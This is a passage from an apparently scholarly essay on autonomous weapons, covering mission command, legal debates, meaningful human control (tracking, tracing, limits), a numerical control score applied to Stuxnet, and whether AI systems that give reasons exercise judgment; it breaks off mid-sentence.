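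Armies already delegate to people in a similar way. Under "mission command", a commander states the purpose of an operation, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide the rest. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to adapt this to machines, and regard closer control as micromanagement. But they say that mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and that several of its principles fit machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant who found stretchers in the trucks would call back because he understood the purpose of his orders, whereas the weapon would hold fire only if someone had anticipated stretchers.

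Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a weapon beforehand is the same as deciding to kill, because nobody can know exactly what the weapon will do. Heller concedes that nobody can know every target in advance, but says this is nothing new. The CAPTOR, a naval mine, launched a torpedo at passing submarines, and soldiers have long fired into places where they only suspected an enemy. Schwarz and Renic answer that newer weapons will choose among a much wider range of targets, and that a soldier firing at a suspected enemy still understands what killing is.

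Renic and Schwarz also raise a stronger, technical objection to Heller's description of these weapons as carrying out rules that people programmed into them. Engineers train a modern recognition system on labelled pictures, and the system learns whatever features separate one label from another. Nobody wrote the rule it uses to tell a truck from an ambulance, and possibly nobody could state it. The commander's limits on time and place are still human decisions, but the way the system distinguishes an ambulance from a truck is not a human decision in the same sense.

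The argument for judging in advance is therefore most convincing when little can change between launch and attack, as with the captain's automatic gun on the open sea. If a drone searches for targets for two days over a region that people are fleeing, much of what its commander considered will be out of date before it fires.

### Jamming, missiles and an enemy who does not wait

Armed forces also have practical reasons to want these weapons. A remotely piloted drone stops being useful when the enemy jams or hacks its link. Schmitt and Thurnher expected this to push the United States away from keeping a person in the loop. They also mention staffing. By one estimate, a single Predator drone needed at least 55 people.

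Speed matters even more to a ship under attack. A missile that its radar first detects 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in about 17 seconds at 900 metres a second, perhaps with another close behind. Crews who stop to discuss each missile will not survive for long. Renic and Schwarz quote General John Murray of the US Army, who asked a military academy audience in 2021 whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions about which robots in an attacking swarm to engage.

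Schmitt and Thurnher extend this to combat in general. Each side tries to observe, orient itself, decide and act before the other can, so a force that waits for human approval will lose the initiative to one that doesn't. China and others were already developing weapons with autonomous features in 2013, when Schmitt and Thurnher called it irresponsible to give up such weapons before anyone fully understood them.

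The missile example is convincing, and Sparrow, who wants a treaty, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted. But missiles over open sea are seldom mistaken for civilians. The example is also less relevant to slower targets, such as a convoy twenty minutes from the next town, which a person has time to look at.

Jamming does not by itself require machines to select targets either. A drone that loses its link can turn back, circle, or continue towards the target its pilot has already chosen. It needs to select a target itself only if its commander wants it to look for a new one. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers can't affect.

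An enemy who does not wait gives us reason to expect these weapons, but that does not show that they are permissible. An army may not shoot prisoners just because the other side does. Still, losing to an invader is also a moral harm, and it would be unreasonable to ask the government of an invaded country to ignore it.

### What drones in Ukraine do

Accounts of drones in Ukraine often confuse terminal guidance with machine selection. In terminal guidance, a pilot picks out a target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. Only machine selection, in which a drone searches an area and picks its own target, makes it an autonomous weapon.

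Heller (2025) gives Ukraine as an example of a state that replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons. He cites a July 2024 *New York Times* report about a quadcopter that locked on to Oleksii Babenko and then flew itself, using its camera to follow him. Babenko headed the company that made the drone and was riding a motorcycle to demonstrate it. The episode gives Heller's example little support, because it shows software taking over the steering but not choosing whom to attack in combat.

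Machine selection is much harder to confirm from outside. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the truck. Manufacturers can gain from exaggerating what their software does, and an army accused of an unlawful strike may prefer to play it down. In November 2026, Anews reported that armed forces were building more and more autonomy into their systems, but that doesn't show which drones choose their own targets. It is reasonably clear that some drones in Ukraine can finish an attack on a target a person chose. It is not publicly known whether any of them chose their own targets in 2025 and 2026, or how often.

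Terminal guidance also weakens the military case for further autonomy, because it deals with jamming near the target and leaves the choice of target with a pilot. But it doesn't let one person launch fifty drones and walk away, which an army short of pilots will also want.

### Whether existing law is enough

Many supporters of autonomous weapons see no need for new law. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law of armed conflict already prohibits some conceivable autonomous weapons outright and others when commanders misuse them. A complete ban would add little protection and might deprive armies of weapons that would have harmed fewer civilians. Arkin agrees that armies may not use such weapons until the weapons can meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. He would hold scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers accountable for violations. *Warfare*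 suggests that the operator who activates the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself.

Before using a new weapon, states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether its use would be legal. Heller insists that they not leave this check to the companies selling the weapon.

Supporters are right that the law covers these weapons, but governments disagree about whether it is sufficient. Because of the responsibility gap, the law constrains a commander less as his weapon becomes harder to predict. The state that checks a weapon is also usually the one that wants it. Lawyers disagree about what existing law requires, so the claim that it is sufficient can mean different things. The law rules out a great deal if the ICRC is right that the person who activates the weapon must judge every strike in advance, but it permits more if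 Sari is right that some verification must happen after launch.

One of Schmitt and Thurnher's reasons is also dated. In 2013, they called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. In 2026, the ICRC warned that the risks had intensified that year.

### Killing without anger

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear lead to atrocities. But they object that some of the worst killing of the twentieth century was cold and orderly, and that autonomous weapons could encourage more killing of that kind. They say explicitly that these weapons are not morally close to genocide. They examine what weakens people's resistance to killing, using three conditions from the psychologist Herbert Kelman.

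The first is authorization, in which someone in authority approves the violence and others stop asking whether it is right. Renic and Schwarz think software could acquire a similar authority because it seems neutral and better informed. The second is routinization, in which the work is split into small technical tasks and nobody doing them has to consider whether to kill. The third is dehumanization, which they see in a system that represents its target only as a set of measurements and a probability.

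They find the same pattern in Vietnam, where US commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead and soldiers treated almost anyone in loose black clothes as a possible enemy. In the later American drone campaign, standards for choosing targets slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama said afterwards that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

People did all this without autonomous weapons, so these cases mainly show what bureaucracies can do. Arkin could reply that the remedy is a machine that refuses unlawful targets, which is true if the target profile is lawful. If a commander enters a profile as broad as the black clothes in Vietnam, some soldiers may refuse to act on it, but the weapon will attack everyone who fits. Arkin himself notes that armies may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders. A machine that can't refuse would carry out a criminal order even though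 it never gets angry.

### More accurate strikes, and more of them

Obama's remark also raises the problem of how often these weapons are used. A lower error rate saves lives only if the number of attacks doesn't rise too much, and cheap weapons that put no pilot at risk are tempting to use.

Machines that make fewer errors per strike can still increase the number of wrongful strikes if an army uses them to strike more often. Suppose an army that relies on people carries out 100 strikes and gets 10% of them wrong, which makes 10 wrongful strikes. It then buys machines that get only 5% wrong, but because they are cheap it carries out 400 strikes, and 20 of them are wrongful. At half the old error rate, the army carries out more wrongful strikes than before once it exceeds 200 strikes in total.

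This assumes that the extra 300 strikes would not have happened otherwise. Suppose they replace 300 artillery strikes, of which 10% would also have been wrongful. The old total would then be 40 wrongful strikes, and the machines would have halved it. A supporter has to show that the machines replace worse attacks, and a critic has to show that they add new ones. The American drone campaign gives the critic some support, but it is only one campaign, and people chose the targets.

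The law does little to limit the total. Commanders normally assess proportionality one attack at a time, so each of the 400 strikes could be lawful on the information available, and no rule limits their number. Heller's test has the same limitation because it compares a machine with a soldier in a given combat situation. A weapon could pass the test every time even if the war as a whole killed more civilians.

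## Meaningful human control and what it requires

The third position would let machines select some targets, provided that people still control the use of force. How much it permits depends on what counts as control, which campaigners, philosophers and soldiers have defined differently since 2013.

### From a campaign phrase to a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But his ministry's 2011 doctrine described a drone that finds and reports targets, and called it "only a small technical step" to have the drone fire based on its own sensors. According to the doctrine, that would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed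 the legal principles. The promise and the doctrine are consistent only if "human control" means very little. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and to explain what that involved.

The group proposed three requirements. First, the people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects there, and the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon makes a series of attacks that each need separate consideration.

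In June 2013, a minister told the House of Commons that a person always sets the parameters when a defensive weapon runs in automatic mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters can't be enough for meaningful human control, because somebody sets them for every autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2015) added that control must also be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

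Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already used. In a piece for Just Security they argued that any usable definition has to fit those weapons, and also has to address three fears: that nobody will be accountable, that people will shift moral responsibility for killing onto machines, and that the weapons will run out of control. Their own definition has three components:

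- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

Testing and training were not on Article 36's list. The new definition also refers to the use of weapons rather than to individual attacks, which leaves more room for a commander to decide once and launch a weapon that attacks several times. The Center for a New American Security, which published the primer, did not endorse the concept, and its statement to the UN talks left open whether the concept was useful or necessary (CNAS, 2015).

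### Tracking

Neither list explains why its items amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory that does. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is really their own. A man with severe agoraphobia who can't go outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but can't act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and apply both conditions to the whole system of people and machines.

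Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They make this precise with Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which knowing something depends on what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a commander will not strike if children are present, and the software reports that there are none. Even if the report is correct, the software tracks the fact only if it would have reported children had there been any.

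They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, but a test on similar photographs would not have revealed the problem.

The system's behaviour must also change when people's reasons change, as a commander's would if the supposed children turned out to be young men carrying explosives. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers usually measure control by the causal link between an operator and a machine, whereas tracking concerns how closely the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons. A person operating a drone with a misleading display may therefore have less control than someone who launched a simple weapon an hour ago.

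The relevant reasons can be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's, so a weapon that blocked an order to fire on a hospital could still be under human control. Human control doesn't make an attack right, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the law. They count the weapon as under her control, which is why she is guilty.

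### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. Similarly, a commander who can do nothing about a strike as it happens may be responsible because of what she knew when she launched the weapon. A pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should likewise find out beforehand whether it will let him do what he ought to do, and its engineers should make it possible for him to find out.

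Tracing can fail even when nobody intends harm. For example, programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders do accept responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so the tracing condition is not met. Naming a responsible officer before each launch, as Heyns suggested, would not fix this unless the officer also understood the weapon.

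Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes how accurate it is compared with weapons that people operate, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently do all this.

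Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold a position between those of Asaro and Roorda. Asaro wants a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda, a writer on military targeting, thinks humans can keep control without being involved at that stage if commanders follow procedures such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that an earlier decision can be enough, but they do not accept that following the procedure ensures anyone understands the weapon.

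### Limits that a commander can set

A commander can't work out from tracking and tracing what to enter before launch. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area, duration, situations and scale are more practical, and most of them work by reducing what she has to foresee.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its camera covers a strip one kilometre wide. It searches about 33 square kilometres in twenty minutes and 600 in six hours. If there is one civilian truck for every ten square kilometres, and the software mistakes one in twenty of them for a military truck, a twenty-minute flight produces a wrong match about one time in six, while a six-hour flight produces three on average. The software is equally accurate on both flights, and only the commander's limits differ. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* similarly proposes assessing weapons by time,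 geography and discernment.

Such limits help only if the weapon behaves predictably within them, which is a reason to prohibit unpredictable weapons outright, as the ICRC wants. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund, find that most definitions of meaningful human control include predictability, along with training, accountability and the power to intervene. An operator should be able to change the weapon's settings, switch it off or stop it attacking a particular target, and must have enough time to understand what is happening first.

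Human intervention while a weapon is operating and limits set on it beforehand can partly replace each other. If those limits leave the weapon able to do little by itself, it matters less that nobody can stop it partway through.

### A ship's gun, a searching munition and a ranked list

On the open sea, a ship's anti-missile gun does well on tracking. The captain wants to destroy only missiles that threaten the ship, and a small, very fast object heading for the hull is almost certainly one of these, so the radar's measurements identify the right targets. Near an airfield they may not, and the gun could fail as the classifier did when shown a husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that simplifying a machine's surroundings can improve tracking, for instance by giving driverless cars their own lanes. An empty sea gives the gun similarly simple surroundings.

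Tracing is also fairly easy to satisfy. A trained captain knows what the gun fires at, chooses when to switch it on, and expects to answer for it. Intervention is harder to satisfy because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to act. If control required a person to be able to stop each shot, the gun and similar defences would not qualify. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) points out that many countries already use such defences to keep simultaneous attacks from overwhelming a ship or base. The captain can still switch the gun off after a first mistake, which limits the damage but does not prevent it.

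A munition that searches a large area for hours is much harder to justify. According to Scharre and Sayler (2016), this freedom to select targets over a wide area is what would distinguish future autonomous weapons from those in use. If the munition targets trucks, it may fail to track the facts, because a military truck and a refugee's truck can look the same to its sensors. It can also fail to track reasons. If a ceasefire begins in the third hour, the commander no longer has any reason to destroy trucks, but a munition without a working radio link will keep searching for them. Restricting it to air-defence radars in an empty desert would largely solve the first problem but not the second.

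The munition could meet the tracing condition if its commander knew how often it makes mistakes and accepted responsibility for them. But if she launched it over a road full of refugees, that knowledge would only make her more culpable. Tracing can identify who is to blame for a reckless launch, but limits on area and duration are better at preventing one. Article 36's original test is stricter still, because it arguably requires a person to consider separately each truck the munition finds over six hours, and nobody does.

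Suppose staff give a language model descriptions of forty possible targets and ask which to strike first, and an officer then approves each strike. The model carries out no attacks itself, and every strike meets Article 36's requirement of a positive human action, but the approvals are little evidence that the ranking tracks the right reasons. A tester could check by adding a line saying that families have moved into the warehouse ranked third, which should move the warehouse down the list or off it. The tester could then restore the original text and shuffle the order of the descriptions, which should not change the ranking. A model that passes the first test and fails the second is responding to the relevant facts, but also to the order of the descriptions, which is irrelevant.

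Even a model that passed both would face a problem raised by Kozlovski (2025) in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, which is that reasons sometimes don't settle a choice. Someone deciding between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, without the two being exactly equal. Similarly, one target might be a bridge that the enemy will need next week, and another a depot that supplies tonight's shelling but stands beside a block of flats. Two competent commanders could rank these differently without either making a mistake. The model still has to put one first, and its numbered list hides the fact that the reasons didn't settle the order.

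Kozlovski examines several proposals for choosing which reasons a system should follow and finds that none clearly deals with cases where the reasons leave the choice open. Telling the system to follow only good reasons doesn't help, for example, because those are often the reasons that leave it open. Kozlovski leaves solutions to later research. Staff could at least ask the model to mark pairs of options that the reasons don't rank and leave their order to the officer.

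The ranked list probably does worst on tracing. Kozlovski retells the case of Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to think it isn't, and it gives no reasons for its advice. He can explain why he trusted the program but not why it advised against her. An officer using an opaque ranking is in much the same position. As with the programmers and the commanders, the model's engineers may know its weaknesses without knowing anything about this war or feeling responsible for it, while the officer feels responsible but doesn't know the weaknesses.

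The gun comes closer to meeting both conditions, even though a person approves every strike on the list and none of the gun's individual shots. This is a good reason to judge control by tracking and tracing rather than by counting human approvals. But a well-tested model whose officers had studied its errors could meet the conditions better than a gun with an untrained crew.

### Organisations, judgment and command

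All three cases concern what one commander or officer can do, but military decisions seldom belong to one person. According to Ekelhof, as summarized in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), control is spread over the targeting cycle rather than located at a trigger. For example, a pilot may bomb coordinates sent from headquarters after analysts have identified the target, lawyers have checked it and a commander has approved it. Assessing only the pilot's control would miss most of the control over the strike. The same applies to the officer who approved the convoy strike.

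Ekelhof's account describes armies more accurately than a picture of one person controlling one weapon. The danger of distributed control is that everyone may rely on someone else. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people in a hierarchy made the decisions that led to the weapon's use. But the programmers and commanders who each trusted the other were also part of an intact hierarchy. Distributed control still needs something like tracing to check that at least one person in the chain both understands the weapon and is responsible for its use.

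The United States instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that it criticises meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous. "Appropriate" is hardly more exact than "meaningful". The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters more, because a person can finish judging before launch, whereas control suggests a continuing ability to affect what happens. A commander might think hard before launching the six-hour munition and have no control over it afterwards, while a sailor with a hand on the gun's off switch has some control without having judged anything. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's expert group has moved from meaningful human control to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which requires both but lets the amount of each depend on the context.

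Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command". Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for instructions that commanders would decide in advance for a range of situations, much as patients leave directives about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, with the machine as the subordinate. They object to control because of jamming and speed, as supporters of autonomous weapons also do.

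Their main example is an invented rescue. A commander under fire loads an unconscious soldier into a driverless vehicle, which offers him three routes to the field hospital: a fast one across open ground, a slow, well-hidden one, and one in between. He picks the one in between. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round it would add 7%. The vehicle sends him a message, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

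Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good subordinate would show, and for an ambulance it probably is. It is much less attractive if the vehicle is armed and the limit it exceeds is the edge of the area where it may attack. A lost signal would then give a weapon more freedom just when nobody could correct it. An army could prevent this by making some limits absolute, so that the machine stops when it reaches them. But those limits would then provide the control, and "command" would describe only the freedom left inside them. Hepworth and colleagues also rest accountability on controls across a whole team of people and machines, which makes it easier to overlook the one person that tracing requires.

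### Putting a number on control

Nayak and colleagues tried to measure meaningful human control over autonomous cyber weapons, which choose their own targets and actions within limits that a state has authorised. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on each of five questions about the state that uses it, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. One of their cases is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges and that they attribute to the United States and Israel.

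| Question | Weight | Stuxnet's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state understand the system? | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Can it predict what the system will do? | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.138 |
| Can it override the system? | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.087 |
| Does it have time to intervene? | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Can it audit what happened? | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.44 |

The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It equals 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With π at 0.85 and R at 15, the pass mark is 0.875. Stuxnet and the other ten operations in the study fall far short of it.

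The weights are arbitrary, and Nayak and colleagues call them "illustrative, not fitted". They gave the most weight to overriding the system because the EU's AI Act and ICRC guidance stress the ability to stop a machine, but they found no published survey in which experts had weighed the five factors against each other. No court has adopted 15 as the value of R. It is unclear why a ratio of advantage to harm should determine how easily a state must be able to stop a weapon.

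Stuxnet still fails, because its best score is 0.60 and no choice of weights could lift its total above that. The weights matter for borderline systems. A system with perfect scores on four questions and 0.60 on override has a total of 0.88, so it just passes. If the weight on override rises from 0.30 to 0.35, and the others shrink in proportion, its total falls to 0.86 while the pass mark rises to about 0.88, and it fails. A high total can hide a weak override, so Nayak and colleagues also require a separate check on every score, which is more informative than the total.

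The scores are uncertain too. The only system that passed was an imaginary, well-governed cyber defence system, which Nayak and colleagues scored at 0.91. Three copies of a language model scored it independently from the same instructions and gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, which is below the pass mark. For use against wholly civilian targets, the pass mark is 0.98, and the system fails on both sets of scores.

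### Whether the phrase is too vague to be useful

Critics suspect that governments agree on meaningful human control because each can decide what it means. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, support the concept but treat it as a placeholder. They find that governments agree only that humans should remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Britain illustrated the risk in 2013, when ministers could promise human control while their doctrine described a drone firing without it.

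A possible reply is that good laws are often vague. The law of armed conflict forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, and Article 36 points out that the law doesn't define when harm becomes excessive. People have worked out what the rule means by applying it and arguing about it. An exact definition of control might also suit some weapons but not others. A requirement to approve each shot, for example, wouldn't suit the ship's gun. But the rule on excessive harm binds armies even while they argue about its meaning, whereas a phrase that governments have only endorsed doesn't oblige them to change anything.

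The vagueness also has limits. Most people who use the phrase seriously would agree that a person who only sets parameters, or only presses a button on cue, does not have meaningful control. Definitions have also become more specific about what users must know. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN talks in March that users' "functional understanding" of a system is a key component, which resembles the first half of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is more exact than the phrase itself, although they admit that people can still disagree about which reasons are relevant, and so about whether a system tracks them.

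Some of the confusion about meaningful human control could easily be removed by specifying what is being controlled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that the phrase spread without Article 36's words "over individual attacks". People who use it may therefore mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. For example, a captain who switches on an anti-missile gun for ten minutes clearly controls the weapon, but whether she controls each attack depends on whether those ten minutes count as one attack or twenty.

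## Whether an AI system that gives good reasons is exercising judgment

A language model that ranks targets can also explain its ranking, often more clearly than a tired staff officer. If a good explanation shows judgment, a model could supply some of what Asaro, the US defence department and the UN's expert group expect from people.

Reasoning means producing steps that lead from premises to a conclusion, as a language model does in its written explanations. Judgment means deciding what matters in a particular case, including whether the question was framed correctly, and being accountable for the result. This definition of judgment is open to dispute because its last requirement excludes any machine that nobody can hold accountable, and someone who thinks machines can judge would probably drop that requirement.

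### What judgment adds to reasoning

The oldest source for the distinction is Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what to do. It concerns particular situations, which people learn about through experience, so he thinks a young person can be a good mathematician but not yet practically wise. He separates it from cleverness, the skill of reaching any goal, good or bad, because a practically wise person also has good goals, which require good character. He also separates it from understanding, because someone with understanding assesses what others say about practical matters but doesn't issue commands. A program that recommended strikes well might have something like cleverness or understanding and still lack practical wisdom.

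Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote in the 1960s. It parodied a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding, which is a programmable computation, from choosing, which comes from judgment and can consider things like emotions (summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*). *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) shows that Weizenbaum drew on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote of American policymakers that they "did not judge; they calculated".

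In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no upper limit on computers' intelligence. He had argued that a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. His main claim was the moral one that computers might reach "correct" decisions in law or psychiatry, but on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". Berry (2024) quotes this passage at length in *Judging Computation*.

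Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, calls the calculating that computers excel at "reckoning" in *Reckoning and Judgment*. He describes judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", suited to the situation at hand. In his view, nothing in AI as then conceived came close to what judgment requires. His 2019 book on the subject predates today's chatbots. But according to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks the obstacle is how programs engage with the world, not a lack of computing power, so larger models alone wouldn't overcome it.

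Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay give judgment a narrower and more exact role. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, for example by classifying a shape on a screen as a truck. Judgment is "the specification of payoffs", meaning deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

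Let *p* be the chance that the trucks on the country road are military, *B* the benefit of destroying a military convoy, and *C* the harm of destroying a civilian one. If these were the only considerations, a strike would be worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). A commander who thinks the harm is nine times the benefit needs to be more than 90% sure that the trucks are military, and one who thinks it is 99 times the benefit needs to be more than 99% sure. If the software puts the chance at 95%, the first would strike and the second would not, and a better camera wouldn't show which of them has weighed the harm correctly. The law of armed conflict doesn't reduce to this formula, but it leaves commanders to make the same kind of comparison.

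Goldfarb and Lindsay think machines can take over a task if someone can state the payoffs precisely in advance, because one act of judgment then covers many cases. For example, when a diagnosis points to a clear treatment, a developer could write that treatment into the software. But treatment for depression or diabetes varies so much between patients that a doctor has to judge each time. In war, they expect the balance between machines and human judgment to depend on the task.

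| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment can be defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Judgment is difficult** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

The four accounts disagree about a commander who gives civilian lives almost no value. For Goldfarb and Lindsay, he has made a judgment that a machine can carry out. Aristotle would call him clever at best, and Smith would say he lacks the ethical commitment that judgment needs. Goldfarb and Lindsay also think people can complete some judgments in advance, as supporters of autonomous weapons do, while Aristotle and Smith tie judgment more closely to the situation in which someone acts. Weizenbaum's objection is the hardest to resolve through better engineering, because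 he asks whether computers ought to do certain tasks even if they do them well.

He was less clear about what judgment is. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, an admiring review, complained that he had described the defects of calculation without saying what the alternative consists of. One of Angus's own examples suggests part of an answer. A teacher says you can't add apples and oranges, but you can if you call them pieces of fruit. Arithmetic can't determine whether that description suits your purpose. A program can likewise count "people near the weapon", but the total won't show whether a medic and a gunner belong in the same count, and deciding that is part of framing the question correctly.

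### The case that reliable answers are enough

Functionalists define a mental ability by what it does, regardless of what produces it. On this view, judgment may just be reliably getting cases right, including unusual ones. People say a doctor has good judgment because her patients do well, without first examining her inner life. If a program matched the best officers over thousands of varied cases, including those where the right decision was to wait, it would be hard to say what it lacked.

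John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued against Weizenbaum in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He rejected the claim that different experience makes computers alien, noting that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. When a computer program gave bad answers about policy, he blamed the assumptions someone had put into it, not rationality. He also asked why attempting computer psychiatry should be immoral if researchers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as they would a drug.

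The comparison with deaf and blind people is weaker than McCarthy thought, because deaf and blind people have human bodies and needs and grow up among other people. But language models, which neither man was discussing in 1976, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including soldiers' memoirs and court judgments. This probably makes them less alien than the computers Weizenbaum had in mind.

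Human judgment is also often poor. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. The formula was substantially more accurate in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were in only 6% to 16%. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that this is prediction, which they already leave to machines, but people also differ widely when they have to weigh a case. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court granted it to 88%. They can't both have been judging well. A program would at least be more likely to treat similar applicants alike.

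The functionalist needs a way to tell which answers are right, and this is harder for judgment than for prediction. Staff can often find out later whether a truck was military, but another person has to judge whether an officer should have waited ten more minutes. A test of a machine's judgment therefore measures how far it agrees with the people who marked the test. A functionalist can accept this, since armies assess officers in much the same way. There are also few comparable cases in war, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a shrewd enemy to change the problem once a machine has learned to solve it. A good record is therefore weaker evidence in war than in a hospital.

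Part of Weizenbaum's objection applies even to a program that is always right. A program that relied on a bad clue, such as the snow behind the wolves, would eventually make mistakes, and a broad enough test would reveal the problem. But if a court program always reached the right verdict from the defendant's postcode, most people would still object, because a defendant is owed a verdict based on what he did. As with Asaro's comparison between killing and a trial, it is less clear that soldiers in battle are owed the same.

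Functionalists can also hold that the machine exercises judgment while a named officer is responsible for the decision. This arrangement is coherent, and armies may well adopt it. But it would satisfy the tracing condition of meaningful human control only if the officer understood how the machine could go wrong.

### Moral advice from a model and from an ethicist

Studies in which people rate moral advice provide one kind of evidence for the functionalist. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, write advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. A sample of 900 Americans rated how moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct the advice from GPT-4o and Appiah was. GPT-4o scored slightly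 higher on all four.

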